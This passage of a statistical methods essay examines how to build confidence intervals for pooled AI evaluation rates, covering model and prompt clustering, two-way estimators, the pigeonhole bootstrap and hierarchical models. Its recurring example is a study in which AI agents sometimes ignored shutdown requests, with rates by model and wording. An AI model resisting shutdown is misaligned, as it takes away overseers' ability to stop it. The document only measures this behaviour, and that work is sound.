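The threefold increase he found on the reading test DROP came from 9,622 questions that share only 588 passages. MGSM has 250 questions, each in ten languages. If a model always got all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the clustered standard error would be $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times the ordinary one. The actual ratio of 1.88 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

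Miller also expects models to agree to some extent on which questions are hard, even when the models are unrelated. That agreement helps anyone comparing two models, because the luck of the questions partly cancels in the difference. It hurts anyone pooling them. If two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be with separate questions, but the variance of their average is one and a half times as large. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for the difference, but his formula gives one half.)

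### Several models on the same questions

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends this framework to any number of models. In his model, the score of model $g$ on question $i$ is

$$s_{ig} = \mu + \alpha_g + \delta_i + \gamma_{ig}, \qquad \sum_g \alpha_g = 0 .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over the listed models, and $\alpha_g$ is the fixed difference between model $g$ and that average. The question effect $\delta_i$ is random and shared by all models. The remainder, $\gamma_{ig}$, includes any particular difficulty that one model has with one question. Another random effect covers groups of related questions. With two models, the method reproduces Miller's paired comparison.

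Mandujano Reyes applied it to six openly available models with about seven billion parameters each, which all answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8 to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, but only three still did after correcting for multiple comparisons. His first statistical model had random effects for subjects but not for individual questions, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two AI models. Adding random effects for questions reduced it to 1.30. A statistical model that omits them loses most of the benefit of giving every AI model the same questions.

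He compares models and reports no pooled figure, but the variance of one follows from his equation. Averaging over $G$ models and $Q$ questions makes the $\alpha_g$ cancel, which leaves

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{GQ} .$$

If the models were draws from a population with variance $\sigma_\alpha^2$, the variance of the average would have a third term, $\sigma_\alpha^2/G$. The published standard errors are about 1.14 points for a single model and 1.28 for a paired difference, which implies a correlation of about 0.37 between two models' scores on the same question. The six models' average accuracy of 26.4% then has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The binomial formula, applied to all 8,982 answers, gives 0.5. Adding more models of the same kind could never reduce the standard error of the average much below 0.7 points, because they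 would all answer the same 1,497 questions.

### When the evaluator has tested every model of interest

Leaving out $\sigma_\alpha^2/G$ may look like a trick for getting a narrower interval. Survey statistics supplies the justification. Suppose the claim concerns a list of $M$ models with true rates $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and mean $P$, and the evaluator draws $G$ of them at random and measures their rates exactly. The variance of the average rate in the sample is

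$$\left(1 - \frac{G}{M}\right)\frac{S^2}{G}, \qquad S^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(p_j - P)^2 .$$

The factor in brackets is the finite-population factor. To derive it, write $f = G/M$, and let $I_j$ be 1 if model $j$ is in the sample and 0 otherwise. Each $I_j$ has variance $f(1-f)$. Two of them have covariance $-f(1-f)/(M-1)$, which is negative because choosing one model leaves fewer places for the others. The deviations $d_j = p_j - P$ sum to zero, so the products $d_i d_j$ over all pairs with $i \ne j$ sum to $-\sum_j d_j^2$. The variance of the sample average is therefore

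$$\frac{f(1-f)}{G^2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{M-1}\right)\sum_j d_j^2 = \frac{f(1-f)}{G^2}\,M S^2 = (1-f)\,\frac{S^2}{G} .$$

When $G = M$, the variance is zero, because the evaluator could not have drawn any other sample. The table applies the formula to ShutdownMod's seven models, using the spread of their observed rates for $S$ and weighting the models equally.

| Models on the list, $M$ | Factor, $1 - 7/M$ | Standard error from the choice of models |
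|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.62 points |
| 14 | 0.5 | 1.24 points |
| 28 | 0.75 | 1.52 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.76 points |

An evaluator has to test three quarters of a list to halve this standard error. The intermediate rows also hold only if the tested models were drawn at random from the list. Choosing the seven most prominent of 14 models could bias the average in ways the factor does not capture. The method of selection matters in every row except the top one.

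Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) build a general theory on this idea in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023. The paper is about the average effect of a treatment. They write $q$ for the share of the population's clusters that enter the sample. Differences between clusters add to the true variance in proportion to $1 - q$, but the usual clustered formula includes them in full, as if $q$ were close to zero. The formula therefore overstates the variance by an amount proportional to $q$, which can be very large when each cluster contains many observations.

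Their main example estimates the effect of college on earnings from 2.6 million US census records, in 52 clusters (the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). The standard error is 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Since the data include every state, they argue that neither is right, and their own method gives 0.0035. This is larger than 0.0012 because college attendance differs from state to state. A plain average, such as a pooled safety rate, doesn't have this complication.

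An earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), uses a simulation to isolate the role of sampling. They created ten million units in 100 equal clusters. A treatment had an effect of −1 in half of the clusters and +1 in the other half, so the true average was zero. They then sampled 1% of the units at random, so every cluster appeared in the data. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the unclustered one was 0.004. Over 10,000 repetitions, the unclustered intervals had accurate coverage, while the clustered ones contained the true value far too often.

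Abadie and colleagues also point out that the sample contains no information about $q$. Evaluators therefore have to state the list, preferably before seeing the results, because afterward they could call almost any set of models complete.

### Why clustering by model overstates the error

Mandujano Reyes's equation shows what goes wrong if someone clusters by model when the models are fixed. The observed rate of model $g$ is $\mu + \alpha_g + \bar\delta + \bar\gamma_g$, where the bars denote averages over the questions. The question average $\bar\delta$ is the same for every model, so it drops out when one subtracts the pooled rate. The squared model-clustered standard error, with the usual correction, therefore has the expected value

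$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_g \alpha_g^2}{G-1} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{GQ} .$$

Unlike the correct variance for fixed models, this variance includes a term for the differences between models and omits the term $\sigma_\delta^2/Q$ for the choice of questions. It is too large whenever the extra term exceeds the missing one. The excess is severe in ShutdownMod, where the model-clustered standard error is 1.74 points and the one that allows for different tasks is at most about 0.39.

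The excess depends on how much the models differ. Mandujano Reyes deliberately chose six models of similar accuracy, and clustering by model would give his average a standard error of about 0.8 points, the same as the correct figure. The agreement is a coincidence, because the clustered standard error reflects differences between models, while the correct one reflects the choice of questions. If the models were even closer in accuracy, clustering by model would make the interval too narrow.

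### What the ShutdownMod interval covers

Biyani and colleagues treat the models as a fixed list when they compute their intervals. Each time they resample, they use the same draw of tasks for all seven models, so a task that provokes several models counts as one chance event. Their interval for the pooled rate is no wider than about 2.9 to 4.4%, and it describes how these seven models would respond on other tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 2.

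They state that the intervals leave out uncertainty about scoring and about the wording of the shutdown request. Leaving out wording matters a good deal, because non-compliance ranged from 1.1% for the cancelled-task wording to 6.4% for the scheduled-shutdown wording. If the six wordings were a random sample of the ways an operator might ask, they would contribute a standard error of about 0.9 points, more than twice what the tasks contribute.

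The interval for a fixed list of models also applies only to the setup in which they were tested, so it doesn't extend to other kinds of work. The same seven models had a pooled rate of 0.80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, and 1.37% on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions with developers. Both rates are well below the Terminal-Bench interval, although Biyani and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in interface and scoring rules. The software around the agent matters even more. In the main experiment, an agent could check the digital signature on a shutdown request. In separate runs on the same Terminal-Bench tasks without any way to verify requests, the seven models' average rate was about 17%, and Fable 5's rate rose from 0 to 23%.

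### Leaving out one model at a time

A pooled rate for a fixed list of models can depend heavily on one model, and an interval that holds the list constant does not show this. One way to check is to recompute the result with each model left out in turn. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, combine this check with task-clustered intervals. They tested whether a prewritten plan helps AI agents complete simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. Agents in the control condition received shuffled words from the retailer's policy, matched to the plan's word count. They measured task success rather than safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

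The plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points across 265 matched pairs of runs from four models and 23 tasks. Zhang and colleagues resampled tasks to compute a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36 points.

| Model left out | Effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 1.15 to 13.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.05 | −2.02 to 11.79 |
| Doubao Pro | 8.16 | 1.58 to 15.15 |
| Kimi 32K | 10.20 | 4.02 to 16.67 |
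| Qwen Turbo | 5.37 | −1.49 to 12.56 |

The effect is positive in every row, but the interval includes zero when either DeepSeek or Qwen is left out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direction is stable and that the strength of the evidence depends on which models are in the pool. They also excluded a fifth model because it never succeeded without a plan. It never succeeded with a plan either, so including its 27 pairs would lower the estimate to about 6.5 points.

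The same check on ShutdownMod's pooled rate of 3.6% gives 2.3% without Qwen 3.8 27B, 2.8% without DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 4.3% without Fable 5. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek, the two worst models, moves the rate below the task-based interval. The pooled rate depends even more on one model for one of the six wordings, which tells the agent to stop because of a production incident. That wording's pooled rate is 6.08%, with an interval of 5.14 to 7.05%, but Qwen's rate was 27.5% and no other model's reached 10%. Without Qwen, the other models' rates average 2.7%.

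The model-clustered standard error can be calculated from these recomputed rates. The method, called the jackknife, sums the squared deviations of the seven leave-one-out rates from their mean, multiplies by 6/7 and takes the square root. For ShutdownMod this gives 1.74 points, exactly the model-clustered figure. Someone who regards the seven models as a sample reads 1.74 as the error in the estimate. On the fixed-list view, the individual leave-one-out rates are more useful, because they show which models the average depends on most.

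### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The main objection to fixed lists is that authors seldom limit their conclusions to the items on the list. The psychologist Herbert Clark named the problem in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a critique of the statistics in psychological research on language. In a typical experiment, a group of people responded to the same set of words, and the researchers ran a test that treated the people as a sample but the words as fixed. The test supported a conclusion only about those words, yet the researchers drew conclusions about language in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for sampling of only the people or only the words gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

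In a study like ShutdownMod, the models take the place of the words. Suppose a reader treats the task-based interval, about 0.77 points either side of the estimate, as an interval for AI models in general. If models vary as much as these seven do, the standard error for that broader claim is about 1.8 points. The interval extends less than half a standard error in each direction, so its coverage is about one third instead of 95%. This calculation is rough because seven models give a poor estimate of how much models vary, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the shortfall.

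It is easy to slip from a claim about the tested models to a claim about models in general. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues state that prewritten guidance improves success by 7.17 points, but they do not mention there that the figure comes from four models, one of which did slightly worse with the guidance. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni describes a more cautious "slow" approach, in which researchers assume that a finding holds only in situations very similar to those studied. A blog post on his argument, *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, replies that even this can be too generous, because a pattern in a sample may not hold in the population the sample came from. An AI evaluation that restricts its claim to the tested models therefore still needs an interval that allows for different prompts.

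Defenders of the fixed list can answer that clustering by model doesn't justify claims about future models either. A sampling interval applies only to the population the sample came from. An evaluator could not have sampled next year's models this year, and developers may change their training because of results like these. Abadie and colleagues insist that researchers define a finite population and state whether it contains clusters that are missing from the sample, and "future models" is not a defined finite population. A model-clustered interval can serve as a forecast only if future models resemble draws from the same distribution as present ones, which the present data cannot test.

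The answer is sound, but it limits both kinds of interval. If no sampling interval covers next year's models, the narrower one based on prompts doesn't either, and the spread between current models is still the best available evidence of how much a new one might differ. The answer also doesn't apply to existing models that nobody has tested. To cover those, an evaluator can list the existing models, test a random sample of them and use the finite-population factor. If seven models were tested from a list of 20 deployed ones, a spread like ShutdownMod's would give a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of models alone.

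## The case for clustering by model and by prompt

A regulator who asks how often AI models ignore shutdown requests usually cares about models and tasks that nobody has tested. Clustering by model alone accounts for chance in the choice of models, and clustering by prompt alone does the same for prompts. Two-way clustering accounts for both, because it allows dependence between any two trials that share a model or a prompt.

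### Splitting a score into its sources

Suppose $G$ models each receive the same $P$ prompts, $R$ times each. The score of model $g$ on run $r$ of prompt $p$ is then

$$y_{gpr} = \mu + a_g + b_p + c_{gp} + e_{gpr} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate of unsafe behaviour over the whole populations of models and prompts. The model effect $a_g$ is model $g$'s rate over all prompts minus $\mu$, and the prompt effect $b_p$ is prompt $p$'s rate over all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $c_{gp}$ is what remains of the probability that model $g$ misbehaves on prompt $p$ after subtracting $\mu$, $a_g$ and $b_p$. The run noise $e_{gpr}$ is the outcome of run $r$, 0 or 1, minus that probability.

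For example, suppose the overall rate is 4%, a model's rate is 10% and a prompt's rate is 9%. The model effect is 6 points and the prompt effect is 5. Adding both to the overall rate would give a probability of 15% for that pair. If the model actually misbehaves on that prompt 40% of the time, the interaction is 25 points. When it misbehaves in a run, the run noise is 60 points, the difference between 100% and 40%.

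*Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017) shows that this decomposition loses no generality when the models are independent draws from one population and the prompts are independent draws from another. The parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. For instance, a prompt that provokes most models might also have unusually large interactions.

Because the parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the pooled rate is the sum of four variances. The pooled rate averages $G$ model effects, $P$ prompt effects, $GP$ interactions and $GPR$ noise terms, so

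$$\operatorname{var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{GP} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{GPR} .$$

More runs reduce only the last term. More models reduce every term except $\sigma_b^2/P$, which depends only on the number of prompts.

### What the spread between models leaves out

When every model is tested on the same prompts, the average prompt effect, $\bar b$, cancels out of the differences between the models' rates, whether the models are fixed or sampled.

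The model-clustered standard error uses only those differences. With the usual $G/(G-1)$ correction, its square has the expected value

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{GP} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{GPR} ,$$

which lacks the term $\sigma_b^2/P$. No cleverer use of the $G$ model averages would recover it, because together they contain only one draw of $\bar b$.

Hansen and Lee's assumption of independent clusters also fails here, because the averages of any two models that share prompts have covariance $\sigma_b^2/P$. If each model had its own prompts, that covariance would be zero, and the random choice of prompts would create dependence only within a model, which the theory allows.

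To see how much the missing term can matter, suppose a study has 50 prompts. The prompt effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the models' observed averages have a standard deviation of 4.65 points, the value in ShutdownMod. The 4.65 already includes interactions and run noise, so the true standard error with $G$ models is $\sqrt{4.65^2/G + 5^2/50}$. The coverage figures assume a multiplier of 1.96 and that the spread is estimated without error.

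| Models | Model-clustered SE | True SE | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.76 points | 1.89 points | 93% |
| 43 | 0.71 points | 1.00 points | 83% |
| 700 | 0.18 points | 0.73 points | 36% |

With seven models, ignoring uncertainty about prompts matters little, because uncertainty about models is much larger. The two contribute about equally at 43 models. With 700, which an evaluator could reach by running one standard test on many customers' deployments, the model-clustered standard error is only a quarter of the true one. As the number of models grows further, the model-clustered interval shrinks towards zero width, but the true standard error never falls below 0.71 points, so coverage also falls towards zero.

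If each of the 700 models had its own 50 prompts, the prompt term would be $5^2/35{,}000$ instead of $5^2/50$, and the standard error of 0.18 points would be correct.

Real prompt effects can be smaller or larger than 5 points. In ShutdownMod, the bound of 0.39 points on the task-based standard error implies that the 50 tasks' rates have a standard deviation of at most about 2.8 points. Replacing 5 points with 2.8 in the hypothetical raises coverage with 700 models to only 57%. Single questions can differ much more than tasks that average over many trials. Mandujano Reyes's results on MMLU-Pro imply question effects with a standard deviation of about 27 points, although averaging over his 1,497 questions reduces their effect on the standard error.

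### When shared prompts do no harm

The undercoverage disappears if the claim concerns only the prompts in the study. For example, a licensing authority might require every deployed agent to take the same published 50-item test, and an auditor might want the average failure rate on that test across all agents. The target is then $\mu + \bar b$ instead of $\mu$. An unusually provocative set of prompts raises the target and the estimate by the same amount, so it causes no error.

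Sharing prompts also creates no dependence between models in this case. In Menzel's framework, the rows of a data table (here, models) are independent given the properties of the columns (here, prompts). If the auditor samples agents independently, their totals on a fixed set of prompts are independent, and the theory for clustering by model applies. With 700 agents, the standard error of 0.18 points is correct and a nominal 95% interval has 95% coverage for that set of prompts. The same interval has 36% coverage if it is read as a claim about similar prompts in general.

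Fixing the prompts doesn't remove other links between models, such as shared training data.

### The two-way estimator

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, proposed a variance estimator for data with two overlapping sets of clusters. It combines three ordinary clustered variances:

$$\hat V_{\text{two-way}} = \hat V_{\text{model}} + \hat V_{\text{prompt}} - \hat V_{\text{overlap}} .$$

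Here $\hat V_{\text{model}}$ is the squared standard error clustered by model, and $\hat V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the same quantity clustered by prompt. $\hat V_{\text{overlap}}$ is clustered by cell, where a cell is all runs of one model on one prompt.

$\hat V_{\text{model}}$ estimates the total covariance for pairs of trials that share a model, and $\hat V_{\text{prompt}}$ does the same for pairs that share a prompt. Pairs that share both are counted in both terms, so the estimator subtracts their covariance once. Pairs that share neither have zero covariance under the assumptions.

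Two hypothetical studies, C and D, each test four models once on each of the same four prompts and record eight unsafe outcomes in 16 trials. The scores are listed in prompt order.

| | Study C: scores | Total | Study D: scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Model 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
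| Prompt totals | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

The pooled rate is 50%, so every residual is 0.5 or −0.5, and each model's residuals sum to its number of unsafe outcomes minus 2. The calculation below omits small-sample corrections.

| Quantity | Study C | Study D |
|---|---|---|
| Squared model totals, summed | 6 | 0 |
| Squared prompt totals, summed | 6 | 0 |
| Squared cell residuals, summed | 4 | 4 |
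| Model + prompt − overlap | 8 | −4 |
| Divided by $16^2$ | 0.031 | −0.016 |
| Two-way standard error | 17.7 points | Undefined |

In study C, clustering by model alone gives 15.3 points and the binomial formula gives 12.5. Clustering by both model and prompt gives a larger estimate because some models misbehave more than others and some prompts lead more models to misbehave than other prompts do.

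In study D, the estimated variance is negative, so its square root, the standard error, is undefined. Every model misbehaves on half of the prompts, and every prompt elicits misbehavior from half of the models, so neither models nor prompts seem to differ in their average rate of misbehavior. All the variation comes from the particular pairing of model and prompt. The overlap term is therefore larger than the sum of the model and prompt terms it is subtracted from.

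Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, recommend leaving out the subtraction and using $\hat V_{\text{model}} + \hat V_{\text{prompt}}$. The sum cannot be negative, and it needs only two one-way clustered variances, which standard software provides. It tends to be too large because it counts the overlap twice. It gives 21.7 points for study C and exactly zero for study D, and a zero is no more useful than a negative variance.

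Negative variance estimates are common enough that econometricians are still working on remedies. *Jackknife inference with two-way clustering* (2024) discusses two existing methods for avoiding or reducing the problem and introduces a third that always avoids it. It also reports that two-way intervals often perform poorly in finite samples even when the variance estimate is positive.

Based on the published figures, the standard error for ShutdownMod is 1.74 points when clustered by model and at most 0.39 points when clustered by task. The square root of the sum of their squares is at most 1.78 points, so allowing for the shared tasks adds at most 0.04 points to the model-clustered standard error.

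A claim that also covers other wordings of the shutdown request needs a third set of clusters, grouped by wording. The six wordings contribute a standard error of about 0.9 points, and adding all three variances gives a combined standard error of about 2.0 points. This figure is rough because six wordings and seven models are both very small samples.

### Resampling models and prompts together

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the observed one. The ordinary bootstrap draws individual trials, which breaks up the groups that share a model or a prompt. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, calculated the resulting error for 100 million Netflix film ratings, where each rating shares a film and a customer with others. The ordinary bootstrap understates the contribution of differences between films to the variance by a factor of about 56,200.

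Owen's alternative applies directly to a crossed evaluation:

1. Draw $G$ models with replacement from the models in the study.
2. Independently draw $P$ prompts with replacement.
3. Keep the trials where a drawn model meets a drawn prompt. A model drawn twice and a prompt drawn three times contribute their shared trials six times.
4. Recompute the pooled rate, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

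The spread of the recomputed rates estimates the standard error. For a fully crossed study with one run per cell, Owen's formula for the bootstrap variance reduces to

$$\left(1-\frac1P\right)\hat V_{\text{model}} + \left(1-\frac1G\right)\hat V_{\text{prompt}} + \hat V_{\text{overlap}} .$$

The pigeonhole bootstrap therefore adds the overlap that the two-way estimator subtracts. The methods are easy to compare when neither models nor prompts have effects of their own, because all three components then have about the same expected value.

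| Method | Approximate combination | Study C | Study D | Average variance estimate with no model or prompt effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way estimator | model + prompt − overlap | 17.7 | Undefined | About right |
| Sum of one-way variances | model + prompt | 21.7 | 0 | About twice the truth |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | model + prompt + overlap | 22.5 | 12.5 | About three times the truth |

The standard errors for studies C and D are in percentage points. Only the pigeonhole bootstrap gives a usable figure for study D. When model or prompt effects are substantial and the study is large, the overlap is small compared with the other parts, and all three methods give nearly the same result.

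Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method from a very broad class gets this variance exactly right, even when every cell has one observation and all effects have constant variance. Menzel explains that a bootstrap variance is a nonnegative quadratic function of the data, and no such function estimates the variance consistently in every case. The two-way estimator is exempt from McCullagh's result only because it can be negative. Owen notes that one could correct the pigeonhole bootstrap by subtracting twice the ordinary bootstrap's variance estimate, but the result could again be negative.

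Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the method to any number of crossed factors. They give each model and each prompt a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, instead of redrawing them, and weight each trial by the product of its model and prompt weights. The overestimate of the variance grows with the number of factors. With three, such as models, tasks and wordings, the method counts the variance from the three-way interaction about seven times. This matters little when the separate effects of the factors account for most of the variance, and Owen and Eckles consider even a threefold overestimate far more acceptable than the underestimates from the ordinary bootstrap.

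### Limit theory for crossed data

Cameron and colleagues tested their estimator in simulations but did not prove that it works. Applied economists adopted it anyway, and by 2018, according to Davezies and colleagues, the paper by Cameron and colleagues was the most cited econometrics paper since 2009. Davezies and colleagues then supplied a general proof. It assumes that relabelling the models or the prompts would not change the joint distribution of the data, and that cells sharing neither a model nor a prompt are independent. It also requires the numbers of models and prompts to both go to infinity.

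The proof starts from a theorem of David Aldous and Douglas Hoover, under which each cell in a data table of this kind is a function of three independent random variables, one for the model, one for the prompt and one for the cell itself. Davezies and colleagues then approximate the average by a sum of two parts, one depending only on the model variables and the other only on the prompt variables, and show that the approximation error becomes negligible. Each part is a sum of independent terms, so the classical central limit theorem applies to it.

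The cell variables drop out because few pairs of trials share both a model and a prompt. With seven models, 50 prompts and one run per cell, there are 350 trials and $350^2 = 122{,}500$ ordered pairs, including each trial paired with itself. Of these, 102,900 share neither model nor prompt and have zero covariance. Another 17,150 share only a model, and 2,100 share only a prompt. The remaining 350 share both, and their proportion shrinks as the study grows.

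Let $m$ be the smaller of $G$ and $P$. When every cell has the same number of runs, the theorem gives

$$\sqrt m\,(\hat p - \mu) \;\to\; N\!\left(0,\; \lambda_G\,\sigma_a^2 + \lambda_P\,\sigma_b^2\right),$$

where $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_P$ are the limits of $m/G$ and $m/P$. The precision of the pooled rate depends on whichever is scarcer, models or prompts, however many trials there are.

*Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019), a later paper by the same three economists, considers designs where one side grows much faster than the other. The faster-growing side's $\lambda$ is then zero, and only the scarcer side contributes to the limit. The hypothetical study with 700 models and 50 prompts is close to this case, since prompts contribute 94% of the variance. With seven models and 50 prompts, models contribute 86%.

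The theory also covers unequal numbers of trials. Davezies and colleagues allow the number of trials in a cell to be random, zero in some cells, and correlated with the outcomes. This matters for ShutdownMod because its trial counts are related to the models' rates of non-compliance. The target is then the same ratio of expected counts as in the audit of 400 deployments, with cells in place of deployments. An earlier proof for regressions required nearly all cells to become empty as the study grew, whereas in a crossed evaluation nearly all cells contain trials.

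Owen takes the pattern of trials as given and derives an exact variance for any pattern with at most one trial per cell:

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat p) = \frac{\nu_{\text{model}}\,\sigma_a^2 + \nu_{\text{prompt}}\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{n}, \qquad \nu_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g n_g^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ combines interaction and run noise. The average cluster size $\nu_{\text{model}}$ also appears in Hansen and Lee's conditions, and $\nu_{\text{prompt}}$ is its counterpart for prompts. In ShutdownMod, a trial shares its model with about 2,930 trials on average and its task with between 410 and 420. A given variance between models therefore contributes about seven times as much to the variance of the average as the same variance between tasks. Owen also warns that if the rows with the most data are the most variable, an estimate of $\sigma_a^2$ that weights all rows equally will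 understate the variance of the average.

### When the limit is not normal

The limit above has zero variance if $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are both zero. The pooled rate then converges faster, but its error may not be normal. Menzel's example sets each outcome equal to

$$y_{gp} = \alpha_g\gamma_p + \varepsilon_{gp},$$

where $\alpha_g$, $\gamma_p$ and $\varepsilon_{gp}$ are independent with mean zero. Study D has this form if the scores are measured from their average of one half. Models 1 and 2 have $\alpha = 1$ and the others have $\alpha = -1$, prompts 1 and 2 have $\gamma = 0.5$ and the others have $\gamma = -0.5$, and there is no noise. One type of model falls for one type of prompt, and the other type falls for the rest.

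The average of the products $\alpha_g\gamma_p$ over a full table is the average of $\alpha$ times the average of $\gamma$. Each of these averages is approximately normal, so after multiplying by $\sqrt{GP}$ the limit is

$$\sigma_\alpha\sigma_\gamma Z_1Z_2 + \sigma_\varepsilon Z_3 ,$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal variables. A product of two independent normals is not normal. It falls more than three standard deviations from zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a normal variable.

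Nothing similar happens when the data have only one set of clusters. With two, Menzel proves that no method can estimate the limiting distribution with uniform consistency, meaning with an accuracy guaranteed at a given study size whatever the true distribution, because a real study cannot reliably distinguish very small model and prompt effects from none. He offers one bootstrap that becomes accurate as the study grows for any one distribution, and another that is uniformly accurate if cases like study D are ruled out. The two can be combined into a method that is always valid but conservative.

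A pooled safety rate is unlikely to run into this problem, because all the models would need the same rate, and so would all the prompts, even though particular pairs behaved very differently. Menzel notes that the normal limit returns if either $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ has a mean other than zero. In ShutdownMod, the models' rates are far from equal, ranging from 0 to 11.7%. The problem is more likely in studies of a change. A new safety instruction, for example, might reduce unsafe behaviour for some model-prompt pairs and increase it for others, with hardly any average effect for any model or prompt.

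### How many models and prompts are enough

Davezies and colleagues simulated studies with equal numbers of row and column clusters and one observation per cell. They generated each outcome from a normal variable, with 20% of its variance from the row, 20% from the column and 60% from the cell. In one version, the outcome was 1 if the variable was positive and 0 otherwise, which resembles an evaluation of a behaviour that occurs half the time. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over 1,000 simulations.

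| Method | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 30 × 30 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way estimator | 83.7% | 92.1% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sum of one-way variances | 93.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 95.2% | 97.0% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 95.3% |

The two-way estimator needs about 30 clusters in each direction for its coverage to be within about a point of 95%. Its variance estimate was negative in 0.8% of the smallest studies. In another version, which had unequal cells and estimated a regression coefficient, 9% of the variance estimates were negative with five clusters in each direction, and coverage fell to 75.5%. The two more conservative methods did much better, and Davezies and colleagues conclude that these methods may be reliable with as few as five clusters in each direction.

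That conclusion may be too optimistic for safety evaluations. In the simulations, the row and column effects are normally distributed and the behaviour is common. In ShutdownMod the behaviour is rare, and two of the seven models account for two thirds of the squared residual totals. The simulations also don't include studies with few models and many prompts, which is how AI evaluations are usually designed. Most of the uncertainty in such a study comes from the models, because there are fewer of them, so a cautious evaluator would keep the multiplier of 2.447 from the t distribution for seven models. With a two-way standard error of at most 1.78 points, the ShutdownMod interval is then $3.6 \pm 4.4$, compared with $3.6 \pm 4.3$ when clustering by model alone.

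### Partial versions in recent AI evaluations

Some evaluators resample several levels of a benchmark without crossing them with models. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents that operate phone apps. Each app had its own set of task templates, which the agents attempted under different configurations of data and appearance. In simulations based on the results, a bootstrap that resampled only the repeated attempts had 17% coverage. Coverage rose to 56% when the bootstrap also resampled configurations, and to 95% when it resampled task templates as well. This addresses the prompt side of the problem thoroughly, though with the apps held fixed, but each interval is for a single model and so doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of models.

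*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) came closer to a crossed analysis, although its clusters were people rather than models. Ding studied whether a model that gives the same answer repeatedly is more likely to be right, using 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from AI models on 394 test questions. Different participants often ran the same question. The main bootstrap drew participants with replacement and then drew questions within each participant. Ding notes in an appendix that this is not a "full two-way crossed resample over globally shared cases", and ran a separate bootstrap that redrew questions as a check.

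A two-way interval can include zero even when both one-way intervals exclude it. One of Ding's main findings is that agreement predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1 than for its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation was 0.18 lower for GPT-4.1. The interval was −0.31 to −0.03 when clustered by participant and −0.27 to −0.03 when clustered by question. Adding the two variances, which tends to make the interval too wide, gives roughly −0.36 to 0.00, so the GPQA result is borderline. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.26 lower, and the same calculation gives about −0.43 to −0.09, which excludes zero.

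## The case for a hierarchical model

Clustered intervals rely on limit theorems that need many models, and the interval from ShutdownMod's seven models extends below zero. An evaluator can instead describe the dependence in a statistical model, with terms for how AI models differ, how prompts differ and how the two interact. In *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing evaluations, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach partly because of cost. They say conventional methods need at least 20 to 30 observations per group, which can be too expensive to collect when testing AI agents.

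### A logistic model of the trials

Let $\pi_{gp}$ be the probability that model $g$ misbehaves on prompt $p$. A hierarchical logistic model sets

$$\log\frac{\pi_{gp}}{1-\pi_{gp}} = \mu + a_g + b_p + c_{gp}$$

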